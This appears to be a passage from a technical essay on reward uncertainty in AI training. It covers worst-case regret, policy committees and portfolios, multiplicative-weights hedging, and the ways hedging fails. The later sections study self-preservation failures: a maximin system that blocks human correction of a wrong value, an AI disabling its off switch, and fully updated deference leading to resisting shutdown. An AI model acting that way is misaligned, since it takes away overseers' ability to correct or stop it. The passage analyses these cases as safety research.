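Policies were trained on a proxy reward while a separate gold reward was tracked. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached during training. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement-learning algorithms that optimize the proxy as if it were the true reward.

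| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Pessimism therefore did much worse than no protection at all, while hedging against regret helped. But the uncertainty set in this theory suits pessimism poorly, because it allows the same error for a response that resembles thousands of training examples as for one that resembles none. A confidence set would let the policy keep its well-supported gains. The max-min policies of Liu and colleagues show this, since they improved the true reward in all five tasks when ρ was well chosen.

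Peak gold reward is also an average, taken at the best point in training. It shows how much pessimism lowers the average reward, but it doesn't measure the severity of the rare failures that pessimism is meant to prevent. The lower average probably matters more than those failures for a chatbot that drafts emails. Designers of a system that controls insulin doses may reasonably accept a lower average if the fallback baseline is safe.

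## Keeping several policies instead of one

A single policy has to be acceptable under every reward hypothesis. Designers can instead keep several policies, each close to the best for some of the hypotheses. No policy then has to be a compromise between all the hypotheses, but someone or something must later choose which policy to use.

### Coverage error and selection error

Suppose a selector, such as a user, a classifier or a trial run, picks the policy π̂ from a committee Π. If r is the true reward function, the regret splits into two parts:

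Regret(π̂, r) = [V*(r) − max over π in Π of V(π, r)] + [max over π in Π of V(π, r) − V(π̂, r)].

The first bracket is the coverage error, the value lost because even the best member falls short of the optimum. The second is the selection error, the value lost by not picking the best member. Adding a member never raises the coverage error, but it can raise the selection error because the selector has one more option to choose from.

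In the medical question, a committee has no coverage error if one policy answers fully, which is best under R1, and the other refuses, which is best under R2. A wrong choice between them has a regret of 10, so if the selector is right with probability q, the expected regret is 10(1 − q). General guidance, when worth 7 under both hypotheses, has a regret of 3 and needs no selector, so the committee is better only if q is above 70%. The committee's expected regret is 1 when q is 90% and 4 when q is 60%, and at 50% the selector is no better than the coin toss.

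The worst case depends on the selector's lowest accuracy, not its average. A selector that is right 95% of the time under R1 and 45% under R2 averages 70%, but its regret under R2 is 5.5. Designers can limit this regret by keeping general guidance as a third member and using it when the evidence is weak.

A selector that scores the policies with the reward model the designers distrust will tend to pick the policy that benefits most from that model's errors.

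### Covering most tasks

In *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025) build committees of policies for simulated robots that face many different tasks. They define a committee's value on a task as the value of its best member. A committee is an (ε, 1−δ)-cover if, with probability at least 1−δ over randomly drawn tasks, some member comes within ε of the best possible value.

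The definition deliberately allows the committee to fail on a share δ of the tasks. In the paper's example, five tasks have target speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. Two policies that run at 11 and 21 together succeed on four tasks. If the two had to cover all five, the task at 100 would spoil the training of whichever policy was assigned to it. For reward uncertainty, this is a weaker guarantee than a limit on maximum regret, because the true reward function may be among those left out, and the definition does not limit the loss in that case.

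To build the committee, the designers describe each task by d numbers and sample n tasks. A greedy algorithm draws a box around each sampled task, extending ε in every direction, and looks for a point inside as many boxes as possible. That point represents all the tasks whose boxes contain it. The algorithm sets those tasks aside and repeats the search until it has K representatives. The designers then train one policy for each group of tasks.

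If the tasks differ only in their rewards, and rewards change by at most L per unit change in the d numbers, the best policy for a representative loses at most 2Lε/(1−γ) on the tasks it covers. This is the cover lemma with separate policies. A compromise policy could lose ρ more, where ρ is its largest regret on the representatives. With a committee, the selection error replaces ρ in the bound.

The guarantee on coverage is modest. With n ≥ 9·log(5/α)/(2β²) sampled tasks, the probability is at least 1−α that the greedy algorithm covers a share of

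(1 − 1/e) · (best possible coverage − Kβ),

where 1 − 1/e is about 63%. For K = 3, α = 0.05 and β = 0.02, this requires about 52,000 sampled tasks and guarantees 59% coverage even if three representatives could cover everything. With 100 sampled tasks, as in one of the experiments, the guarantee is empty because Kβ exceeds 1. The running time also grows exponentially with d. Ge and colleagues prove that if d is unrestricted, no fast algorithm can reliably come close to the best position for even one representative, unless P = NP.

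The experimental results were much better than the guarantee implies. Each committee had three policies, and the table gives the results on new tasks after brief adaptation.

| Test | Committee | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Running at a target speed (average return) | −54.0 | −138.0 |
| Moving in a target direction (average return) | 2,086.5 | 1,706.4 |
| Robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 60% | 44% |

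In each test, the committee's members were trained with the same method as the best alternative, which suggests that the gain came from dividing up the tasks. For the robot-arm tasks, a language model turned written descriptions into the numbers used for grouping. Before adaptation, the success rate was 48% with grouping by coverage, 30% with a standard clustering method and 25% with random groups.

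Those figures before adaptation measure coverage alone, because the researchers used whichever member did best. In the table, the selector ran every member for several trial episodes and kept the one with the highest average return. This requires someone to observe the true reward in each trial. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 960 trials per policy are enough to find a member within 0.1 of the best of three, with 95% confidence. Thirty policies need about 1,420 trials each, which raises the total from about 2,900 to 42,500. Trials don't help when nobody can score the results, or when a single bad trial could do serious harm.

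A larger committee did not always do better, even with good selection. Once the committee covered all the training tasks, adding members left each member with fewer tasks to learn from, and the members generalized less well.

### Adding a policy for the worst reward

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, consider every reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, where the weights can be negative and form a vector w of length at most 1. The system learns w only after training, and then uses the policy in its set with the highest value under w. They call the set combined with this selection rule a set-max policy. It has no selection error because the selection uses the true reward.

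The algorithm builds the set one policy at a time:

1. Train the best policy for a random w.
2. Find the w under which the best member's value is lowest.
3. Train the best policy for that w. If it beats every member under w, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose an agent divides its time between two rooms, and w gives the reward for time in each. The set starts with a policy that stays in room 1. Its worst case is w = (−1, 0), with a value of −1. The best policy for that reward stays in room 2, so the algorithm adds it. The worst case for the pair is w = (−0.71, −0.71). Every policy is worth −0.71 under that reward, so the algorithm stops.

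Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly raises the worst-case value, and that when the algorithm stops, no other single policy could raise it. They also show that if the d features are shares of time that add up to 1, no set of policies can have a worst-case value above −1/√d, because a weight of −1/√d on every feature gives every policy exactly that value.

Worst-case value is a poor measure of what the set achieves, though. In the example, a single policy that spends half its time in each room also has a worst case of −0.71. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of the members, chosen without seeing the reward, always has the same worst-case value as the set-max policy. The benefit of waiting for the reward is lower regret. Under w = (0.71, −0.71), the half-and-half policy earns 0 while the set-max policy earns 0.71. The set-max policy has no regret under any w.

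The worst-case method also worked well on average. On 500 random rewards in a small grid world, four of its policies reached an average value of 0.1. To reach the same value, a simpler method that trained policies on one feature at a time needed seven policies, and another that trained them on random weights needed nine.

A set with no coverage error contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the features. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, give a method for building such a set, called a convex coverage set. The set serves the same purpose as Regan and Boutilier's complete list of nondominated policies. If the set is incomplete, the system can do better by switching between its policies during a task. In each state, the system takes the action with the highest value under any of its policies, and the result is never worse than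 following the best single policy throughout.

### Small portfolios for language models

Training a separate language model for every possible weighting of the reward models would be far too expensive. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) start with d reward models, for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, whose relative weights are unknown. They score a policy by its weighted average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They then look for a portfolio that contains, for every weighting, a policy scoring at least (1−ε) times the best possible score, minus δ.

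The PALM algorithm lays out a grid of weightings but computes a new policy only when it can't show that an existing one is good enough. It can often show that one is, because the best possible score is a convex function of the weights. If the best score is 10 with all the weight on helpfulness and also 10 with all of it on harmlessness, it is at most 10 at equal weights. An existing policy that scores 9.5 at equal weights is then within 0.5 of the best. At the end, PALM removes policies the portfolio doesn't need.

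The portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where μ sets the proportional tolerance and α the absolute one. Halving μ roughly doubles this limit for two reward models and multiplies it by eight for four. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 560 policies for two reward models and 86 million for four. In practice, a handful was enough. The table shows the largest portfolio reported for each task.

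| Task | Reward models | Weightings in the grid | Policies computed | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer (rated responses) | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues measured each portfolio's largest shortfall on weightings not used to build it. PALM's shortfall was usually smaller than that of equally large portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weightings, except in a few cases among the smallest portfolios. The comparison doesn't match the computation used to build the portfolios. To build a five-policy portfolio for HelpSteer, PALM computed 11 or 12 policies, while the simpler methods computed only five.

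Spacing the reward weights evenly can add a nearly redundant policy to the portfolio. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a policy with equal weights on two reward models gave almost the same response as a policy that used only the second. PALM instead selected weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, and the resulting policy's response differed from those of both policies that used a single reward model.

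All these scores come from the reward models themselves. They show how well a portfolio covers the possible weightings, but not whether the true objective is one of them.

A user or developer still has to choose a policy. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may dislike the policy trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Comparing responses may be easier than choosing weights, but it only works for qualities the person can judge by reading the responses.

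### Matching the share of people who disagree

The right mix of policies depends on why the hypotheses differ. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, design committees for people who want different things. They weight the reward functions and train a separate policy on each one. The committee is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

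In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. No single ranking represents both groups, but two reward functions, one for each group's ranking, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, are together perfectly calibrated.

A calibrated committee can be small even if the population is large. Suppose we draw k people at random and form a committee with one member for each person's preferences. If a share p of the population prefers a response, the committee's share has an average squared error of p(1−p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 members, this average is at most 0.01, and at least one possible committee does no worse than the average. But finding a perfectly calibrated committee is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known shares.

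Halpern and colleagues instead train the members one at a time, each on the errors that the earlier ones leave. The method needs several people's votes on each comparison, but not the voters' identities. On four data sets, two to four members were enough to beat the lowest error possible for any single reward function that always picks one response. That limit doesn't apply to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can predict vote shares because it gives probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that the committee predicts disagreement better than such a model would.

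Matching the votes doesn't guarantee that a committee's members represent real people. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, the votes on every pair split 50–50. The same is true if the rankings are A, C, B and B, C, A. A committee with the second pair of rankings would therefore be perfectly calibrated for the first population, even though nobody in that population holds either ranking.

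Once the policies are trained, developers can show users responses from several of them, choose the policy that suits each user, or sample policies in proportion to their weights. Sampling makes sense when people disagree about what they want, because each view shapes a proportional share of the responses.

Keeping several policies makes much less sense when there is one right objective that people sometimes misjudge. Suppose 100 annotators judge which of two drug doses is safe, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right more than 99.9% of the time, so a designer who understood the annotators' errors would be almost certain of the answer. A committee of policies calibrated to the annotators' votes would still give the wrong dose about 30% of the weight, and sampling from it would recommend that dose about as often.

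### Hedging over time

A system that makes many decisions can change the weights on its hypotheses as evidence arrives. The standard method is multiplicative weights. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) gives a version for games in which the learner multiplies each option's weight by exp(μ × payoff) after every round, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With N options, T rounds, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable μ, the learner's average payoff is at most √(log N/(2T)) below that of the best single option. For 1,000 options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02. The learner must see what every option would have earned in each round, so this basic version can't be used when the true reward is never observed.

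#### Matching an expert under every reward

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used an expert's demonstrations in place of rewards. Their algorithm puts weights on reward functions instead of policies. In each round, it computes the best policy for the weighted average reward, then lowers the weight of reward functions under which this policy beats the expert and raises the weight of those under which it falls short. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes this as a game between a player who chooses policies and one who chooses rewards.

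Suppose the expert fully answers half of the medical questions and refuses the other half, and this policy is worth 5 under both R1 and R2. If the weights start equal and general guidance isn't an option, the planner might begin with full answers, which score 5 more than the expert under R1 and 5 less under R2. The weight on R2 then rises, so the next policy refuses. Over many rounds the two policies appear about equally often, and choosing a round at random and using its policy matches the expert's value under both hypotheses.

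This works for any finite class of reward functions. The planner can always choose the expert's policy, so in each round its gain over the expert under the current weighted reward is at least zero. Multiplicative weights ensure that the average of these weighted gains over T rounds is at most slightly above the average gain under any single reward function. So, apart from the error in estimating the expert's value, the average gain under every reward function can fall below zero only by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

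The final system draws one of the T policies at random, without using any information about which is better, and follows it throughout. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) notes that a single randomized policy can have the same value. The method needs demonstrations and a model of the environment, but no rewards. It is guaranteed only to match the expert, just as pessimism is guaranteed only to match a reference policy, so its regret can be large if the expert is poor.

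#### Learning from correct answers

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions with many correct answers. The learner answers a question and then sees one correct answer, but never finds out whether its own answer was also correct. It has N reward hypotheses, each specifying which answers are correct, and one of them is true.

Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1. The learner gives the answer that hypotheses with the most total weight accept. After seeing the demonstrated answer, it updates the weights:

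- A hypothesis that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to zero.
- A hypothesis that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's doubles its weight.
- A hypothesis that accepts both keeps its weight.

Suppose two hypotheses accept only answer X, one accepts both X and Y, and the true one accepts only Y. The learner answers X, which wins by three votes to two, and then sees Y. The first two hypotheses drop out, the third keeps its weight of 1, and the true one's weight rises to 2. If the remaining two disagree on the next question, the learner follows the true one.

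This rule makes at most log₂ N mistakes. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so each mistake removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total weight never rises. The true hypothesis never drops out, and its weight doubles after every mistake, so after M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of N. With 1,000 hypotheses, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes however many questions it answers. A majority vote without the doubling can make almost N/2 mistakes.

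Copying the demonstrations can fail where hedging works. Suppose only answer 0 is correct under one hypothesis, both 0 and 1 are correct under another, and every demonstration is 0. Both hypotheses fit the data, so a policy fitted by maximum likelihood may answer 1 to new questions. The hedging rule gives 0, which is correct under both hypotheses.

The rule needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log N/ε to come within ε of a demonstrator who is always optimal. For imperfect demonstrators, the bound rises to log N/ε², the same as for Syed and Schapire's method. Joshi and colleagues note that a reward model with p parameters of 32 bits each has a log N of at most 32p. With a billion parameters, log N can be up to 32 billion, and no computer could store a separate weight for each of 2^(32 billion) hypotheses.

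Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, extends the result to infinite classes of reward functions. A single ε-cover is not enough, because the small error allowed on each question adds up over time. Dewasurendra uses covers at many levels of accuracy, with errors of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and lets all their members vote together. At each level, some member close to the truth survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner's loss is above a threshold for that level. If a cover of accuracy ε has at most (A/ε)^d members and losses lie between 0 and 1, the total loss is at most

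d(log₂ A + 3) + 2,

regardless of the number of questions. For d = 10 and A = 3, this is about 48. The corresponding bound for the best single cover is about 200 after a million questions and keeps growing.

The feedback is still one demonstrated answer per question. If the demonstrations are imperfect, a softer version of the rule adds a loss proportional to the demonstrator's own. In a test with film ratings, the learner chose from 256 menus for each of ten users. The demonstration was the film the user had rated highest, and a model fitted to the ratings served as the true reward. The learner's total loss averaged 3.5, compared with 14.8 for the demonstrations and 7.7 for a learner that kept one estimate of the user's preferences. However, each user's preferences had only one unknown number, and in general the number of voters can grow like the number of questions raised to a power proportional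 to d.

#### Giving more than one answer

Hedging is easier if the learner can give several answers and receive credit for the best. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows this for imperfect demonstrators. Suppose one of two answers is good and the demonstrator picks it 52% of the time. A learner that can give only one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the good one with 95% confidence, but it needs none if it can give both.

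For any finite class of reward functions, giving at least two answers instead of one reduces the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator. With 1,000 reward functions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 400 demonstrations for two answers and 190 for ten. If one policy must match the demonstrator under all 1,000 reward functions, the bounds rise to about 610 for two answers and 400 for ten.

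The learner needs no rewards during training, but the result assumes that someone picks the best answer afterwards. In the example with two answers, a user who can't tell them apart gets the good one half the time, slightly less often than if the learner had copied the demonstrator.

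## Arguments and proofs that a committee can fail

The regret guarantees for committees hold only if the true reward function is in the plausible set or close to it. Designers can make this more likely by enlarging the set, but a larger set weakens the hedge. Even a well-chosen set can lead to bad decisions if the system averages over it carelessly or protects a member that turns out to be wrong.

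### The true reward is missing

One response to an incomplete list of hypotheses is to tell the system that the list is incomplete. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, gives the example of a robot that crosses a room to reach a flag. (Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure.) The robot loses 1 point per turn and 100 points if it runs over a baby. With no other penalties, it drives over any vases in its way, and if breaking vases were banned, it would damage something else that nobody had listed.

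Armstrong's robot instead treats the baby as one example of the things people value. It assumes that about one kind of object in six matters, at 10 points each. Running over an unknown object therefore loses 1.67 points on average, so the robot will take one extra turn to avoid it, but not two. It can also learn from the designers' overconfidence. Suppose they first say that one kind in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, although in hindsight they object to one in three. The robot can extrapolate from these corrections to one in three, and will then take up to three extra turns. Armstrong concludes that a system that accounts properly for all the designers' uncertainty no longer has a Goodhart problem.

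In response, Abram Demski asks in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* why, if optimizing one slightly wrong reward function is dangerous, optimizing a weighted average of several would be safe, since the average is another slightly wrong reward function. Learning may not fix this, because the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Suppose people prefer detailed answers exactly half the time, but the system considers only the hypotheses that they do so 40% or 60% of the time. Each choice it observes multiplies or divides the odds between the two hypotheses by 1.5. The odds follow a random walk, so the system becomes nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis, later of the other, and never settles.

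A system can correct some errors by comparing its past scores with the results. If actions it scored above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, it can lower such scores in future. Demski accepts that this helps with errors that recur, but it does little for extreme scores of a kind the system has rarely seen. The researcher Wei Dai raised a related problem in the discussion of Armstrong's essay. If the designers are certain that some kind of computation has no value either way, when it is in fact terrible, it is unclear how the system would find out. Armstrong concedes in the essay that the system's model may be unable to represent some human uncertainty.

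Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a system can be uncertain about the reward, learn from people and still ignore them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, the system tries to maximize a person's reward, which only the person knows, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it. In Carey's example, the reward depends on an unknown number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A programmer has made a sign error in the system's version of the reward.

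| Action | True value if θ = 0 | True value if θ = 1 | System's value if θ = 0 | System's value if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2 | −50 | 2 | 54 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system doesn't know θ, but the risky action looks better whatever θ is. Averaging, maximin and minimax regret all choose it, and so does unanimity if the safe action is the default. Orders from the person don't help, because the system treats them only as evidence about θ. Carey assumes a 10% chance of the error, which gives a 5% chance of losing 50. The average result is therefore negative, since the result is never above 2.

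The best reply, from the discussion of Demski's essay, is that a unanimity rule can work even if the committee doesn't include the true reward. If every action that is worse than the default under the true reward is also worse under some member, the system never takes an action that is truly worse than the default. This condition holds, for example, when the true reward is a weighted average of the members, because an action can't be worse than the default on average unless it is worse under at least one member.

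Demski thought this argument was worth formalizing. Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, shows what it requires in one simple case. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of features, and the system can find actions that change the features in any combination. The veto condition then holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the members, with no negative weights. Members that score only accuracy and politeness can't protect privacy, because some action damages privacy and leaves the other two unchanged. The condition is easier to meet if the system has fewer actions to choose from, which is one reason to combine a committee with a limit on optimization such as a quantilizer.

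### The set is too wide

A cautious designer might include every reward function that could conceivably be true. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that this can make a good guarantee impossible. The proof uses proportional regret, the share of the attainable value that a policy loses:

(V\*(R) − V(π, R)) / (V\*(R) − V_min(R)),

where V_min(R) is the value of the worst policy under R. Proportional regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. Now suppose the set also contains the negated reward, −R. Negation turns the best policy into the worst, so a policy that loses a share p of the value under R loses 1 − p under −R. One of these shares is at least one half. The same holds for −mR + b with any positive m, because rescaling and shifting a reward don't change proportions.

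The medical question without general guidance is an example. R2 is the reverse of R1, so no policy could guarantee a regret below 5. Adding general guidance made a lower guarantee possible because its values break the symmetry. Turner also shows that if designers assume only that rewards lie in some fixed range, the set always contains such opposites.

Minimax regret can do more harm than doing nothing when the set contains both a reward hypothesis R and its opposite, −R. Suppose the current situation is worth 0 under R, the best policy 1 and the worst −99. The minimax-regret policy is then worth −49 under R, because that makes the regret 50 under both hypotheses. The system would cause great harm under R to limit its regret under −R. Maximin relative to the status quo would be safer but useless, because it would do nothing, as in the earlier shutdown example.

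Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that evidence about people's behaviour can't by itself rule out −R. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. A chess player who usually wins may want to win and choose good moves, or want to lose and choose moves that are bad for that purpose. Both descriptions predict the same games. More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

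A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. A program can turn one description of the chess player into the other by negating both the reward and the planner, which adds very little to its length. Some empty explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that any explanation people would accept is more complex, because it must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

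Excluding the negated reward therefore requires an assumption that behaviour can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. Standard reward learning already uses one, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that annotators choose the better response more often than the worse one. Without that assumption, −r would fit the comparisons as well as r if annotators were taken to prefer the worse response more often.

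If annotators reliably prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the assumption excludes the true reward on those questions. Dropping the assumption keeps the true reward in the set of hypotheses, but the set then also includes the opposite reward.

### Averaging can sacrifice the true objective

Suppose the committee gives the true reward a weight of 0.4 and a wrong hypothesis the other 0.6. Each scores outcomes from 0, the worst achievable, to 1, the best.

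| Outcome | True reward | Wrong hypothesis | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

A system that maximizes the average chooses X, the worst possible outcome under the true reward, even though Y is a fair compromise. As Demski points out, a hypothesis's weight is only the rate at which the system trades it against the others, so a weight of 0.4 doesn't reserve 40% of anything for the true reward.

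The true reward is safe from this only if its weight w is above one half. Its best outcome has an average of at least w, so the chosen outcome must do at least as well. If the chosen outcome is worth v under the true reward, its average is at most wv + (1 − w), and therefore

v ≥ 2 − 1/w.

This guarantees 0.75 when w is 0.8 and 0.33 when w is 0.6. At 0.5 or below it guarantees nothing.

The worst case may be unlikely, since all the hypotheses have to fit the same data and will often agree. If the average of the wrong hypotheses never differs from the true reward by more than e, the chosen outcome is worth at least 1 − 2(1 − w)e, where w is the weight on the true reward. With w = 0.4 and e = 0.1, that is 0.88. But Demski expects the hypotheses to agree mainly on outcomes like those in the data. Powerful optimization searches far beyond these, and may find unusual outcomes that score extremely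 well under most hypotheses and terribly under the true one.

Uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask which hypothesis is true. In the example, the answer would raise the expected value from 0.60 to 1, so it is worth up to 0.40. A participant in the discussion of Demski's essay argued that whenever a plan scores very badly under a plausible hypothesis, the system should seek clarification first. Demski replied that at some point the drawbacks of asking more questions will outweigh the benefits, or the available evidence will no longer distinguish the remaining hypotheses. The system will then optimize their average.

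Demski mentions multiplying the values instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents. X and Z then score 0 and Y scores 0.57, so the system chooses Y. This rule never sacrifices all value under one hypothesis to gain more under the others. But it also means that a single absurd hypothesis, however small its weight, can rule out any outcome by assigning it a value of 0.

Armstrong defends averaging by arguing that anyone who can explain why maximin is safer can use that explanation to build better hypotheses, then average those. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 features of the world are essential, so that losing any one of them makes everything else worthless, but nobody knows which 10. If each possible set of 10 is equally likely, losing one feature has a 1% chance of ruining everything, so the average falls by 1%. Maximin treats the ruin as certain, because that feature is essential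 under some hypothesis. If the feature is already gone, maximin may give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong accepts that the argument works only for features that appear in some hypothesis.

### When there is no compromise to find

Ignoring a hypothesis is sometimes correct. In another of Armstrong's examples, a robot can move between left, middle and right squares. Under one hypothesis it gets a reward of 1 for each turn in the left square, and under the other it gets 1 for each turn in the right square. If the left hypothesis has a probability of 50.1%, the robot maximizes expected reward by going left and staying there forever.

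Suppose that, before the evidence arrived, each hypothesis was equally likely to end up slightly ahead. Following whichever is ahead then gave each an even chance of receiving the full reward. Splitting the time between the squares would give each no more than half the reward, and every crossing would waste a turn in the middle. A designer who cared only about the right square would therefore have agreed to the rule in advance, even though its result seems unfair to the right-square hypothesis, which had almost the same probability.

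The example depends on conditions that often fail. True human preferences are probably more complex than simple proxies for them, so a learning method that favours simple explanations will tend to give them less weight. They may also be harder to satisfy, in which case the system will focus on hypotheses that offer more reward for the same effort. There may also be a good compromise, such as a fourth square with a reward of 0.7 under the left hypothesis and 0.5 under the right one. If the robot can reach that square, its average reward there is 0.60, compared with 0.501 in the left square.

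Diminishing returns create a compromise even where there was none. Suppose each hypothesis values the time in its square by the square root of the share of time, so that a quarter of the time is worth half as much as all of it. (Crossings are short enough to ignore.)

| Probability of the left hypothesis | Best share of time on the left | Average value of that split | Average value of staying left |
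|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 69% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An equal split now has a regret of 0.29 under either hypothesis, compared with 0.5 when returns are constant. Armstrong thinks that much of the fear of optimizing the wrong objective comes from knowing that human values have diminishing returns, so that twice as much friendship doesn't make up for a world without any fun.

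The hedge works only if the hypotheses describe diminishing returns correctly. Suppose a system divides 100 units of a resource between two equally likely hypotheses. x units are worth √x under the true hypothesis and x under the other. Maximizing the average gives the true hypothesis a quarter of one unit, because beyond that point additional resources are worth more under the other hypothesis. If the designers first normalize both hypotheses to run from 0 to 1, the true one gets 25 units, which provide half of its maximum value.

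### A wrong member that stays in

People may discover that one of the reward hypotheses is wrong and want to remove it. The system might resist, because removing the hypothesis counts as a loss under that hypothesis. One critic of the status-quo maximin proposal worried that a system would prevent people from building a corrected successor, or would alter the successor to keep the mistaken value.

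The reply was that the status quo covers whatever people would do if the system shut down, including building the successor. Maximin rejects any plan that makes a committee member worse off than under the status quo, so the system won't make the successor's values worse off as long as they are in the committee.

The reply limits the damage, but it doesn't guarantee that people can make the correction.

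| Plan | Value under the true reward | Value under the wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |
| Help, then accept correction | 3 | 0 |
| Help, then block correction | 1 | 1 |

Maximin blocks the correction because the lowest value of blocking is 1, while the lowest value of the other plans is 0. Under the true reward, blocking is no worse than a shutdown, but it scores 2 less than accepting the correction. If the committee doesn't include the true reward, nothing limits the loss.

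Wei Dai made a similar objection to Armstrong's proposal, in which the system never fully resolves its uncertainty. Such a system might obstruct people who were trying to clarify their own values, because they might then want to shut it down or change its objective. It could also waste enormous resources on values that people might have had but don't. If designers could make the system accept shutdown, most of the safety would come from that ability. Armstrong answered that the waste may be acceptable if the alternative is a likely disaster, especially if human values have diminishing returns.

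### Asking and deferring

A system that is unsure of the objective might accept shutdown for its own reasons. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with three options. The system can act immediately, which is worth an unknown amount U to a person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

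Suppose an action's value to a person, U, is 10 under one hypothesis, with probability 60%, and −10 under another. Acting is worth 2 on average. If the system waits and the person knows U, the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The system therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks U could be either positive or negative. The system benefits because the person's decision carries information about U. It would have no such reason to stay connected to a switch that lightning might trigger.

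The incentive shrinks as the system becomes more certain. At 99%, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, a gain of only 0.1. Human error can then reverse the choice. Let p be the probability of the likelier hypothesis, here the good one, and suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e under either hypothesis. Waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting 10(2p − 1), so the system waits only if

e < 1 − p.

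The system defers only if the person is wrong less often than its best guess. If it is 60% certain of that guess, it defers to someone who errs 10% of the time, but at 99% it doesn't. People would sometimes want it not to defer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

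Designers could keep a system deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the system can choose from.

#### When the uncertainty runs out

In the off-switch game, the system's only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the system has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the system has learned everything it can, it averages over the remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had a single fixed objective. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown from the start.

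Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask people, but no answer about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

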